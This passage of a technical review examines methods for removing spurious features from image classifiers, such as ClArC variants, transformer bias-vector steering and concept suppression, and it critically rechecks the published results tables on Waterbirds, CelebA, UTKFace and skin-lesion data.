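where z⁻ is now the average over pictures that contain none of the k artifacts. The inverse keeps the formula from subtracting shared parts twice. Take the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and a picture that differs from the reference point by (1, 0). Subtracting its component along each direction separately would remove (1, 0) and (0.36, 0.48), leaving an error of (−0.36, −0.48). The joint formula leaves (0, 0). It still has a price, since removing ten independent directions fixes ten dimensions of the representation for every picture.

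### Correcting only some pictures

A feature that misleads a classifier about one class can be essential for recognising another. Bareeva and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises horses partly by the striped hurdles they jump over. Removing the hurdle direction may also weaken the representation of stripes in general, which the classifier needs to tell zebras from horses. They therefore apply P-ClArC only when a condition holds, and call this method reactive correction, or *R-ClArC*. The network first runs normally, and if the condition holds, the layers after the correction point run again on the corrected representation.

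They tested two conditions, separately and together. The *class condition* holds when the network predicts a class that people have linked to the artifact, such as "horse" for hurdles. The *detector condition* holds when a linear classifier finds the artifact in the representation. In every network, they corrected the output of the last convolutional layer. They used pattern-based directions from generated pairs, the kind of direction that had aligned best with the true shift.

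### A green box that reverses the label

For the first experiment, they rendered 5,000 toy birds of each of two classes, put a green box into 33% of the class-0 scenes and changed the labels of those pictures to class 1. This is a backdoor, because the classifier has to let the box override all the features of the bird. An ordinary artifact appears alongside real features of its class and has a weaker influence. Anders and colleagues found that the two also affect a model's representations differently. They added a small grey patch to photographs in CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset. When they also changed the labels of the altered pictures, an outlier score on the representations detected those pictures perfectly. When they added the patch to a quarter of the airplanes and kept the labels, the same score did barely better than chance. Results with a backdoor may therefore not apply to ordinary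 artifacts such as band-aids in skin-lesion photographs.

The table gives accuracy in percent on clean test birds, followed by accuracy on birds with a green box.

| Network | No correction | Constant correction | Class condition | Detector condition | Both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 98.8 / 12.1 | 40.1 / 100.0 | 40.1 / 100.0 | 97.6 / 97.0 | 97.6 / 97.0 |
| VGG16 | 98.8 / 27.3 | 59.9 / 0.0 | 98.8 / 27.3 | 95.2 / 3.0 | 98.8 / 27.3 |
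| EfficientNet-B0 | 99.4 / 6.1 | 91.6 / 3.0 | 99.4 / 6.1 | 99.4 / 3.0 | 99.4 / 6.1 |

Adding a detector to ResNet18 probably repairs less than the strong results suggest. The percentages fit a test set of 67 clean class-0 birds, 100 clean class-1 birds and 33 birds with a green box, all of class 0. The 40.1% under constant correction is then 67 of the 167 clean birds, which is what a network gets by predicting class 0 for every picture. The reported F1 scores, which average over the classes how completely and how correctly the network identifies each one, also fit this. With the detector on, the system in effect predicts class 0 whenever it finds a green box. That is right for all 33 test pictures with a box, but it would probably be wrong for a class-1 bird next to one.

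The direction itself was well aligned with the shift that the box causes, but clean class-1 birds also had large components along it. Training had taught the network that a green box means class 1, so near the output the box and the class-1 features pointed in similar directions. The example pictures without a box were all of class 0, so the reference point presumably was too. Giving class-1 birds the class-0 value along this direction pushes them across the boundary, much as the land reference turned every waterbird into a landbird. (VGG16 went the other way and seems to have answered "class 1" for everything, which this account doesn't explain.)

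In the other two networks, no form of correction improved accuracy on birds with a box. Conditional correction preserved accuracy on clean pictures, mostly because it changed few or no decisions.

### Ten misleading background objects

The second experiment had ten classes, four of which differed only in the beak, and 1,000 training birds per class. Half of the class-0 scenes contained one to ten kinds of object that appeared with no other class. The researchers matched the total number of background objects across scenes so the network couldn't use the count as a clue.

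| Network | No correction | Constant correction | Class condition | Detector condition | Both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 93.3 / 100.0 | 3.6 / 100.0 | 93.3 / 100.0 | 92.6 / 100.0 | 93.3 / 100.0 |
| VGG16 | 91.8 / 97.0 | 4.6 / 100.0 | 91.8 / 97.0 | 87.6 / 100.0 | 91.8 / 97.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 86.6 / 97.0 | 10.7 / 0.0 | 83.4 / 0.0 | 82.9 / 1.5 | 83.4 / 1.5 |

The first number is again for clean birds and the second for birds with the objects. Removing all ten directions from every picture reduced clean accuracy in ResNet18 and VGG16 to below the 10% expected from guessing. Bareeva and colleagues attribute the damage to overlap between artifacts and classes. In EfficientNet-B0, one artifact direction had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the average feature direction of class 2.

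With the class condition, ResNet18 and VGG16 return to exactly their uncorrected accuracy on both kinds of picture. This is expected if constant correction pushes pictures into class 0, because the class condition limits correction to pictures that the network already assigns to class 0. The correction also couldn't have raised accuracy much on the birds with objects, since these all appear to belong to class 0, where relying on the objects gives the right answer. EfficientNet-B0's decisions did change, and it misclassified nearly every bird with objects.

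The paper also uses heatmaps, which assign each part of the picture a share of the prediction, to measure reliance on the artifact. In ResNet18, the share falling on the ten objects dropped from 5.2% to 3.8%. This suggests slightly less reliance, but a lower share can accompany worse accuracy. In the green box experiment, constant correction cut the box's share in VGG16 from 22.7% to 11.8%, while accuracy on pictures with a box fell from 27.3% to zero.

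### Reflections, band-aids and marker lines on skin

The third experiment used artifacts that occur naturally in the ISIC2019 skin photographs. Band-aids often appear next to moles, lamp reflections next to benign keratoses (harmless scaly growths), and skin-marker lines next to both. One test used ordinary test pictures with and without these artifacts. The other added a reflection to every test picture, which breaks the link between reflections and keratoses. All figures are accuracy in percent.

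| Network and test pictures | No correction | Constant correction | Class condition | Detector condition | Both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, clean | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.3 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| ResNet18, natural artifacts | 80.4 | 80.4 | 80.4 | 82.1 | 80.4 |
| ResNet18, pasted reflection | 50.1 | 45.1 | 59.5 | 46.2 | 50.3 |
| VGG16, clean | 79.5 | 63.8 | 78.2 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| VGG16, natural artifacts | 78.6 | 76.8 | 78.6 | 82.1 | 83.9 |
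| VGG16, pasted reflection | 20.1 | 56.8 | 47.7 | 27.6 | 27.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0, clean | 85.3 | 51.5 | 78.6 | 83.5 | 84.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0, natural artifacts | 83.9 | 60.7 | 58.9 | 60.7 | 58.9 |
| EfficientNet-B0, pasted reflection | 57.9 | 51.7 | 65.7 | 59.8 | 63.0 |

The best evidence for conditional correction comes from pictures with pasted reflections, where the class condition raised accuracy by 9 percentage points in ResNet18, 28 in VGG16 and 8 in EfficientNet-B0. Accuracy on clean pictures did not fall in ResNet18, but it fell by about one point in VGG16 and almost 7 in EfficientNet-B0.

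Under constant correction, EfficientNet-B0 had an accuracy of 51.7% and an average F1 score of 8.5% on pasted reflections, the same scores as a baseline that gives every lesion the most common of the eight diagnoses. VGG16's accuracy recovered substantially, from 20.1% to 47.7%, but was still below this baseline. Under constant correction, VGG16 reached 56.8%, only 5 points above the baseline, and its F1 score was lower than with the class condition (24.3% against 32.1%).

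The results on natural artifacts are harder to interpret because the test set seems to contain only 56 pictures, judging by the percentages. VGG16's rise from 78.6% to 83.9% therefore amounts to three pictures. EfficientNet-B0's drop of about 13 or 14 pictures is too large to attribute to chance. Conditional correction doesn't protect these pictures, because they contain the artifacts that are meant to trigger it. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that correcting only pictures with artifacts can still damage valid features in them.

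In terms of the four levels of transfer, the ordinary test pictures come from the same distribution as the training pictures, and the pasted reflections add a broken correlation. The layer stayed the same throughout and projection has no strength to tune, which is an advantage of the method. But the direction also came from pasted reflections, which the researchers had cut out by the same procedure, so we can't tell from this test whether it would work for reflections from another clinic's lamp or camera. None of these experiments moved to a different dataset or a different kind of shift.

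### When the detector or the prediction is wrong

Conditional correction makes the result depend on one more judgement, which can itself fail on new data. A rough formula shows the effect for a detector. Suppose it finds a share r of the pictures with the artifact and raises a false alarm on a share q of the clean ones. If its mistakes are unrelated to how hard the pictures are, then

accuracy on artifact pictures ≈ r × (accuracy with correction) + (1 − r) × (accuracy without)

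and the same holds for clean pictures with q in place of r. For clean birds in ResNet18's green box experiment, a false-alarm rate of 2% accounts for the fall from 98.8% to 97.6%. The detector was doing most of the work of protecting them, since the correction itself would have cut accuracy to 40.1%.

For skin pictures, the detectors were 91.8% to 100% accurate on held-out data with real artifacts from the original dataset. That data had up to five pictures without the artifact for each one with it, and at that ratio a detector that never found anything would still be right 83% of the time. The pasted reflections were a harder test. In VGG16, constant correction raised accuracy from 20.1% to 56.8%, but correction by detector raised it only to 27.6%, although every picture had a reflection. By the formula, r was about 20%. The heatmaps give about 30%, because the reflection's share of the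 prediction fell from 46.3% to 38.6% with the detector and to 21.1% with constant correction. Both estimates are loose, since constant correction also removed the band-aid and marker directions, but the paper also explains the gap by saying that the correction sometimes failed to switch on when it was needed. The detector's 93.4% held-out accuracy for reflections was evidently a poor guide to how well it would detect reflections pasted into new pictures.

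False alarms could also become more common. Bareeva and colleagues found that clean pictures with pale skin or white patches had large components along the reflection direction in ResNet18. If a detector mistook pale skin for reflections at a clinic with paler patients, and false alarms reached 20%, ResNet18's clean accuracy under the formula would be about 79% instead of 83.3%. False alarms also add up when there are more artifacts to detect. Ten independent detectors, each with a false-alarm rate of 5%, would trigger at least one unnecessary correction in about 40% of clean pictures.

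The class condition did better than the detector on pasted reflections in all three networks, probably because a reflection pushes the prediction towards benign keratosis, which switches the correction on. The class condition needs no separate detector, but it fails when something other than the artifact makes the prediction wrong. If the classifier mistakes a zebra for a horse, the hurdle correction removes the zebra's stripes and makes the mistake harder to undo. If an artifact in new data pushes pictures towards a class that nobody has linked to it, the correction does not switch on.

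Requiring both conditions reduces unnecessary corrections but also leaves more pictures uncorrected when they need it. On pasted reflections, it left VGG16 at 27.4% and ResNet18 at 50.3%, which is nearly the same as ResNet18's starting figure.

### An independent test with very few exceptions

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared P-ClArC with several retraining methods under harsher conditions. They didn't test conditional correction because they considered it too recent. Except for one medical dataset, each training set had only 800 images, with eight (1%) from each rare group, and each validation set had two from each rare group. All networks were ResNet-18s trained from scratch.

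The tasks varied in how complex the misleading attribute was:

- **Squares:** tell a dark square from a bright one, with background brightness as the misleading attribute.
- **Smiling:** recognise a smile in CelebA, with the opacity of an added watermark.
- **Blond:** recognise blond hair in CelebA, with gender.
- **Camelyon17:** find breast cancer metastases in tissue samples, with the colour cast of the hospital that made the picture.
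- **Follicles:** tell two growth stages of ovarian follicles apart, with follicle size. The correlation here is natural, and the whole dataset has 1,507 pictures.

In the symmetric versions, 98% of one class and 2% of the other had the attribute. In the asymmetric versions, 50% of one class and 2% of the other had it. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four groups, followed by worst-group accuracy. It includes RR-ClArC, which retrains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the artifact direction.

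| Dataset | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 |
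| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 |

P-ClArC raised both measures on every dataset, in contrast to the collapses in the toy-bird experiments. But Delzer and Bender also retrained the layers that follow the projection, for up to 25 passes through the data, so the figures don't show what projection achieves by itself. Retraining makes sense here because gender and hospital colour have no artifact-free side. Any reference point is therefore arbitrary, and a head trained on the original representations may put its threshold in the wrong place. For such attributes, Delzer and Bender also used the validation data to choose which side to call artifact-free.

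The gain shrinks as the attribute becomes more complex. Average accuracy rose by 27.5 points on symmetric Squares but by less than 2 on either version of Blond. On symmetric Blond, worst-group accuracy rose from 38.2% to 38.8%, which is one more correct picture out of 165.

These are again tests of a broken correlation. The balanced Camelyon17 test set comes from the same two hospitals as the training images, so it doesn't show how well the correction would work at a third hospital. The Follicles test set keeps its natural correlation, and only averaging over groups compensates for it.

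Choosing the layer was the most important decision and the least reliable. On Squares, projection worked best immediately after the first convolutional layer, which fits the idea that early layers encode simple features. On Blond, test accuracy was highest at position 4 in the symmetric version and position 6 in the asymmetric one, even though the task and the attribute are the same. Position 1 was the worst choice in the symmetric version, where it lowered average accuracy, but it helped slightly in the asymmetric one.

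The right layer is hard to find with two validation pictures per rare group, because one picture changes that group's accuracy by 50 points and the average over groups by 12.5. The search covered 156 combinations of 13 positions, two classes to take examples from, two kinds of direction and three ways of pooling the representation. A network that is right half the time on both rare groups has a 1 in 16 chance of classifying all four of their validation pictures correctly, so about ten of 156 such settings could do so by luck if their errors were independent. On asymmetric Blond, choosing by validation accuracy led to position 1 instead of the better position 6. On Follicles, it led to a probe direction that gave 76.6% on the test set, when a pattern-based direction with otherwise identical settings would have given 81.1%.

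RR-ClArC had a higher average than P-ClArC on eight of the nine datasets but was less dependable. On asymmetric Camelyon17, its average fell just below that of the uncorrected network, and small changes in its settings could change the result drastically.

Both methods also require labels showing which example pictures contain the misleading attribute. Delzer and Bender repeated the tests with labels from SpRAy, a tool that groups pictures by their heatmaps, and obtained usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. With these labels, RR-ClArC lowered average accuracy on Follicles from 72.5% to 68.8%. P-ClArC still raised average accuracy on all five datasets, but on asymmetric Camelyon17 the gain was one point, and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 32.2%. More than a third of the labels were wrong in one of that dataset's four groups.

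## Subtracting a bias vector from vision transformers

In a 2025 ICML workshop paper, Gupta and colleagues left the model's weights unchanged, whereas Delzer and Bender retrained the later layers after each projection. Gupta and colleagues used vision transformers pre-trained on collections such as ImageNet and then fine-tuned on one of three datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA (with blond hair as the label), or UTKFace, a set of 20,000 face photographs in which the label is gender and the misleading attribute is age.

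### Building the vector

A vision transformer keeps a vector for each token (the image patches and the class token). Each layer adds to this vector twice, first the result of mixing information between tokens and then the result of processing each token separately. Researchers call these running totals the *residual stream*.

The bias vector comes from the training pictures of a single class. For waterbirds, it is the average of the class token's activations at some layer over the many pictures on water, minus the same average over the few on land. This within-class contrast, described above, keeps most of the bird signal out of the vector. Landbirds give a second vector, land minus water, which should point in roughly the opposite direction.

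A network with L layers yields L candidate vectors. Gupta and colleagues try each one on validation data, keep the most effective and project it out. According to their equations, they apply this projection after both residual additions in every layer and for every token, so if a layer adds the direction back into the residual stream, it is removed immediately.

The other version uses a separate vector for each layer and token position. For example, it removes from the activations for patch 40 at layer 3 their component along the vector computed for that patch and layer. A common vision transformer size has 12 layers and 197 tokens, which requires 2,364 vectors. The paper describes no step for selecting layers in this version, so a layer's vector is used even if it is bad.

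The paper calls the one-vector version "single layer" and the other "full residual stream". These names are confusing because, according to the equations, both versions change the whole stream, and "single layer" refers only to where the vector came from.

### Subtraction or projection

The paper describes the intervention as subtraction of the bias vector in the abstract, as projection in the equations, and as a single-layer ablation "applied to the [CLS] token" (the class token alone) in the results.

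Subtraction and projection can have very different effects. The earlier classifier has score a + 1.5s, where a stands for the bird and s for the background. Subtracting the waterbird contrast, (0, 2), from every picture lowers every score by 3, so the classifier labels all four kinds of picture "landbird". Subtracting the landbird contrast, (0, −2), makes it label them all "waterbird". If either vector is projected out instead, the classifier labels all four kinds correctly.

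*Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) gives a related reason for preferring projection in language models: inputs show a bias to different degrees, so a fixed shift corrects some too much and others too little. But methods for removing spurious attributes from image representations use both operations. *A²* (2026) mentions RoboShot, which uses projection, and TIE, which shifts the representation away from a spurious vector.

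The Waterbirds results fit projection better. The vector from each class raised worst-group accuracy by at least 13 percentage points and also raised average accuracy, which would be surprising if the two vectors had pushed every image in opposite directions. It is unclear whether the one-vector version changed every token or only the class token at one layer, which matters for interpreting the paper's most puzzling result.

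### Results on the three image datasets

Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in percent.

| Dataset and class used for the vector | No steering | One vector | Per-layer vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, waterbirds | 62.46 / 89.43 | 75.9 / 92.3 | 78.19 / 93.18 |
| Waterbirds, landbirds | 62.46 / 89.43 | 76.5 / 94.1 | 83.95 / 92.49 |
| CelebA, blond hair | 47.8 / 94.9 | 64.84 / 94.15 | 62.22 / 93.47 |
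| UTKFace, male | 74.3 / 84.5 | 79.67 / 88.20 | 50.98 / 74.37 |
| UTKFace, female | 74.3 / 84.5 | 76.50 / 86.09 | 47.11 / 79.16 |

The paper calls the second figure "average-group accuracy", but on CelebA it must give larger groups more weight. One group's accuracy is 47.8%, so the plain mean of the four groups is at most 87%, which is below the reported figure.

On Waterbirds, the per-layer vectors helped the worst group more than the single vector. The paper's text says single-layer ablation gives the largest worst-group gain, but this is true only of CelebA and UTKFace. The landbird vectors did better than the waterbird vectors, perhaps because their rare group is larger and gives a less noisy average. With the single vector, though, the difference is 0.6 points, or about four images if the worst group is the 642 waterbirds on land.

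The drop in average accuracy is clearer on CelebA. The per-layer vectors raised accuracy on the test set's 180 blond men from 47.8% to 62.22%, which is 26 more correct classifications (86 to 112). Average accuracy fell by 1.4 points, a net loss of nearly 300 correct classifications out of about 20,000. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the classifier's users care about the rare group, but the paper's phrase "minimal impact" somewhat understates the drop in average accuracy.

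The one-vector figure of 64.84% doesn't match a whole number of the 180 pictures of blond men, since 116 correct would be 64.44% and 117 would be 65.00%. Another group may have become the one with the lowest accuracy, or the figure may be an average over runs or a misprint. If it refers to blond men, the two versions differ by about five pictures, too few to show which is better.

### The reversal on UTKFace

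On UTKFace, subtracting one vector raised worst-group accuracy by 5.4 points (male) or 2.2 points (female), while subtracting per-layer vectors lowered it by 23 and 27 points. Both versions used the same label, example pictures and vector formula, and differed only in how many vectors were subtracted and where. This is the paper's strongest evidence about predictability, and it is unfavourable because a user could not have foreseen the drop from the Waterbirds or CelebA results, where both versions helped.

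Gupta and colleagues don't explain the reversal. What follows is conjecture.

One possible cause is that age and gender, unlike birds and pasted backgrounds, share visual features. Men differ from boys in their beards and jaws, and a classifier uses those features to recognise men. The difference between two averages of male faces would then still include some of the gender signal.

Suppose a face has two numbers, one for how male it looks and one for age (+1 for adults, −1 for children). Let men be (2, 1), boys (0.5, −1), women (−2, 1) and girls (−0.5, −1). Gender is harder to see in children, so their first number is closer to zero. Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, describe the bias in UTKFace as mostly adults among the females and mostly children among the males. A classifier trained on such data might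 treat age as a sign of being female, with the score

(male appearance) − 0.4 × (age)

where positive means "male". It gets all four groups right, although girls only barely, at −0.1. The male contrast lies along (1.5, 2). Projecting it out moves girls to +0.21, so they are now classified as male. The female contrast lies along (−1.5, 2), and projecting that out moves boys to −0.11, so they are classified as female. In Waterbirds the two classes should give nearly the same line, whereas here they give quite different ones, and each damages the other class.

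A related doubt has come up with text in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026). The method it tests clearly improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words are the spurious attribute. One suggested reason is that a classifier might need these words, even though they can mislead it, to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

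Entanglement alone doesn't explain why a single vector helped, but the selection procedure might. The single vector was the best of L candidates on validation data. If the contrast was reasonably clean at one layer and contaminated at most of the others, the selected vector would come from the clean layer, while the per-layer version would have to use the contaminated vectors too.

Another problem with the per-layer vectors is that the equations take every average from the unsteered network. Once steering alters the first layers, later layers receive inputs unlike those used to compute their vectors, so the steering itself causes a small distribution shift. This would apply equally to Waterbirds, where the per-layer version did best, so it can only be part of the explanation.

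The description of the one-vector version is also unclear. If it changed only the class token at one layer, the reversal may be due to the amount of editing, with a small edit helping and edits at thousands of places doing harm. The reversal could also come from a mistake in the code or the table.

The paper does not report accuracies for all four groups. They would help to separate these explanations, because entanglement of the kind in the example should lower accuracy for girls under the male vectors and for boys under the female ones. The paper also does not report results from adding the per-layer projections one layer at a time, which would show whether the harm builds up gradually or comes from a few layers.

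### Errors in the table and missing controls

The paper's results on its fourth dataset, MultiNLI, should be read with caution. It lists the unsteered language model's worst-group accuracy as 47.8% and its average as 94.9%, which are exactly the CelebA figures and were probably copied by mistake. For the same kind of model, Sagawa and colleagues report 65.7% and 82.5%, and *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports 67.9% and 82.4%. Against these published baselines, the single vector's worst-group accuracy of 69.9% is a gain of 2 to 4 points instead of 22, and average accuracy falls by nearly 3. The row for per-layer vectors lists a worst-group accuracy of 77.67% and an average of 72.99%. The average can't be lower than the worst group's accuracy, so perhaps someone swapped the two figures.

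The comparison with retraining is also less direct than it looks. Gupta and colleagues claim better results on Waterbirds and UTKFace than FFR, which trains a network on balanced synthetic pictures and then on real ones. Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), who introduced FFR in *From Fake to Real*, used a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, while the steered networks are transformers. On UTKFace, FFR scores 67.4% in the worst group, but the transformer scored 74.3% before any steering, so the difference can't be attributed to steering. The workshop paper also credits its FFR figures for Waterbirds and blond hair to *From Fake to Real*, which doesn't include tests on either. The workshop paper's Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI figures for group DRO, which retrains with group labels, are credited to Sagawa and colleagues but exactly match those in *Just Train Twice*. Group DRO is still ahead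 on all three image datasets, with 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 81.6% on UTKFace.

Steering also needs group labels, at least for the images used to compute and select the vectors. How people use these labels in selection can matter a great deal. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings of their retraining method by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%. Gupta and colleagues keep "the single most effective vector" without saying which accuracy they use to judge effectiveness.

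They report no repeated runs, margins of error or random control. Random vectors would be especially useful for UTKFace. If removing a random direction at every layer and position also caused a 25-point drop, the cause would be the amount of editing. If it caused no drop, the cause would be the age vectors. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), which applies a similar projection in vision transformers to suppress misleading text placed over a picture, gives an example of such a test. It varies the strength of the projection, measures the loss of accuracy on clean pictures at each strength, and repeats the intervention on an equally large set of connections outside the ones it had identified.

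Waterbirds again tests transfer only to data where the spurious correlation is broken. Gupta and colleagues presumably used the balanced validation set to select the single vector, which weakens the test. They do not apply a vector from one dataset to another, and they leave domain shift to future work.

No replication of the method seems to have appeared by October 2026. A replication on several networks would be useful because *Steering off Course*, presented at the same workshop, tested three steering methods on up to 36 language models and found that their effectiveness varied substantially across models.

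*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) reports the closest later experiment. It steers CLIP, a vision transformer trained on captioned pictures, with a linear classifier on top that had learned the Waterbirds correlation. The intervention acts on groups of learned features connected across layers, on the grounds that changing only the last layer limits what steering can do. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose by 23%, compared with 5% for a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a representation as a sum of a few learned features. This agrees with Gupta and colleagues' observation that their vectors worked best in the middle-to-late layers. But the paper reports results only for waterbirds and landbirds on land, so any drop in accuracy for birds on water would not show.

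## Finding and suppressing a bias that nobody has labelled

The steering methods described so far require the user to know which attribute misleads the classifier, and usually to have labels showing which pictures contain it. Someone who takes over a finished classifier may have neither. Vitry and colleagues propose a way to find and suppress misleading concepts in such a classifier without changing its weights. They use an *audit set* of held-out pictures that have class labels, such as "waterbird", but no labels for the background. These pictures can come from a validation split, from relabelled deployment data, or from a deliberate stress test.

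### Getting concepts from crops

Vitry and colleagues adapt a procedure from *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) that extracts many candidate concepts at once without using example pictures sorted by concept.

The procedure starts with all the audit pictures that the network classifies as waterbirds, correctly or not. Fel and colleagues select by prediction because they want to explain the model, and correctly classified pictures alone could hide its biases. The next step is to cut crops from these pictures, enlarge them and run them through the network. A crop may contain water but no bird, which helps to separate the two, since they usually appear together.

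The representation comes from the last ReLU layer before the head, so it has no negative numbers. Let each row of a matrix A be the representation of one crop. *Non-negative matrix factorisation* looks for two smaller matrices, also without negative numbers, such that

A ≈ UWᵀ

Each column of W is a concept vector, and each row of U lists how much of each concept a crop contains. Concepts can add together but not cancel out, which tends to produce parts that people recognise. The concept amounts for a new picture are the non-negative weights that bring the weighted sum of the concept vectors closest to the picture's representation. A concept is *active* in the picture if its amount is above zero.

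Vitry and colleagues extracted ten concepts per class from Waterbirds, using crops with a patch size of 50. To choose these settings, they used masks that separate bird from background and checked that at least one concept was consistently mostly background. They therefore used knowledge of the bias to tune the method, although running it requires none.

### Scoring a concept by the classifier's mistakes

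A waterbird that the network classifies as a landbird is a false negative for the class "waterbird". The image shows a waterbird's body, so it probably lacks a water background. A landbird classified as a waterbird is a false positive, and it probably has water behind it. Correcting the false negative should therefore add the water concept, and correcting the false positive should remove it.

To see which concepts a correction would change, Vitry and colleagues compute the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the network's error grows fastest, and take one step the opposite way:

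a′ = a − d∇L

Here a is the image's representation, L is the loss for the correct label and d is the step size. The method sets any negative numbers in a′ to zero and recomputes which concepts are active. For each concept, E_FN is the share of false negatives in which it is active after the step minus the share before. E_FP is the share of false positives in which it is active before the step minus the share after. The bias score is the average of E_FN and E_FP.

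Suppose the audit set contains 40 false negatives and 10 false positives for "waterbird". These counts are invented:

| Concept | Active in false negatives, before and after | Active in false positives, before and after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 8, 40 | 9, 0 | (0.80 + 0.90)/2 = 0.85 |
| Webbed feet | 30, 40 | 2, 0 | (0.25 + 0.20)/2 = 0.225 |

Vitry and colleagues suppress every concept that scores above 0.55, so water would go and webbed feet would stay.

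With two classes and a linear head, we can work out what the score measures. The gradient is then

∇L = −(1 − p)(w₁ − w₂)

where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class, w₁ holds that class's weights and w₂ the other's. All false negatives therefore move along the same line, and all false positives move the opposite way. The step size is 20,000, and 1 − p is above one half for any misclassified picture, so the step probably swamps whatever the representation contained before. In that case, a concept that the head counts only towards "waterbird" is active in every false negative after the step and in no false positive. If it was active beforehand in a share f of the false positives and a share g of the false negatives, its score is

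½[(1 − g) + f] = ½ + (f − g)/2

The neutral value is therefore 0.5, and a threshold of 0.55 selects concepts whose share among the false positives is more than 10 percentage points higher. This would explain why Vitry and colleagues found that the score's reliability increased with step size and then levelled off.

The formula also suggests that a concept that defines the class could score high as if it were a bias. For example, a digit classifier with no colour bias might miss a badly drawn 7 and mistake a hooked 1 for a 7. The shape of a 7 is absent from the false negative and present in the false positive, so the shape concept would score high.

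### Subtracting the flagged concepts

Each class has its own set of concepts, so Vitry and colleagues first combine the sets and merge near-duplicates, meaning vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.95. For a test picture, they subtract each flagged concept's vector multiplied by its amount, then stretch the result back to its original length:

a_sup = a − Σ uₖwₖ

a_new = a_sup · ‖a‖/‖a_sup‖

This is close to P-ClArC with a reference point of zero, but it can remove less than projection does when concepts overlap. Suppose the bird concept is (1, 0) and the water concept is (0.6, 0.8), so a picture with one unit of each is (1.6, 0.8). Subtracting the water concept leaves (1, 0), which is the whole bird concept. Projecting out the water direction leaves (0.64, −0.48), which reduces the bird's first coordinate from 1 to 0.64. The advantage disappears if the factorisation has mixed bird and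 water into one vector.

Stretching multiplies all the weighted sums in a linear head by the same factor, so it can change the prediction only because each class score also contains a constant. Without stretching, that constant would have more influence on the score after the subtraction.

### Results on birds and faces

The control suppresses the same number of concepts, chosen at random from the combined set. All figures are percentages averaged over ten runs.

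| Data and suppression | Overall accuracy | Worst class | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, none | 82.1 | 69.1 | 45.9 ± 1.5 |
| Waterbirds, flagged concepts | 86.4 | 77.6 | 63.8 ± 4.0 |
| Waterbirds, random concepts | 84.8 | 66.8 | 43.7 ± 8.5 |
| CelebA, none | 95.3 | 81.3 | 43.4 ± 2.5 |
| CelebA, flagged concepts | 94.9 | 86.4 | 53.8 ± 4.1 |
| CelebA, random concepts | 94.1 | 79.3 | 45.4 ± 17.9 |

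Vitry and colleagues describe the figures after the ± as standard errors, but ten accuracies with a mean of 45.4% can't have a standard error above about 17 percentage points. The figures are probably standard deviations, which would make the standard errors about a third as large.

On Waterbirds, the gain of 17.9 points in worst-group accuracy is then well beyond chance, as is the lead of 20 points over random suppression. The choice of concepts clearly mattered, but it mattered less for overall accuracy, where random suppression produced 2.7 of the 4.3 points gained. This ResNet-18 also started from a low worst-group accuracy, and suppression raised it to about the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached with standard training. That is far below what retraining with group labels achieves.

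For CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair, Vitry and colleagues reused the Waterbirds settings without further tuning. This is a fairer test of the method, but because the concepts come from CelebA pictures, it tests whether the settings transfer, not whether a direction does. The gain of 10.4 points over the unsteered network is again larger than chance would explain. The lead over random suppression is 8.4 points, only about one and a half times its standard error, and with a spread of 17.9, some random choices probably did as well as the flagged concepts.

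### Why blond men gain although the concepts are not "gender"

Vitry and colleagues checked what the flagged concepts stood for by correlating their activity with the known spurious attribute. The coefficient they used is 0 for no relation and 1 for perfect agreement. Flagged concepts averaged 0.39 for backgrounds in Waterbirds but only 0.16 for gender in CelebA, where the other concepts averaged 0.12. No CelebA concept exceeded 0.4.

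Their explanation is that gender is spread over the whole face, so a method that works on crops of one size can't capture it in a single direction, but can capture local features that carry part of the information. The flagged concepts included long hair, lips, eye make-up, hairlines and dark backgrounds. Suppressing several of them would remove some of the classifier's reliance on gender.

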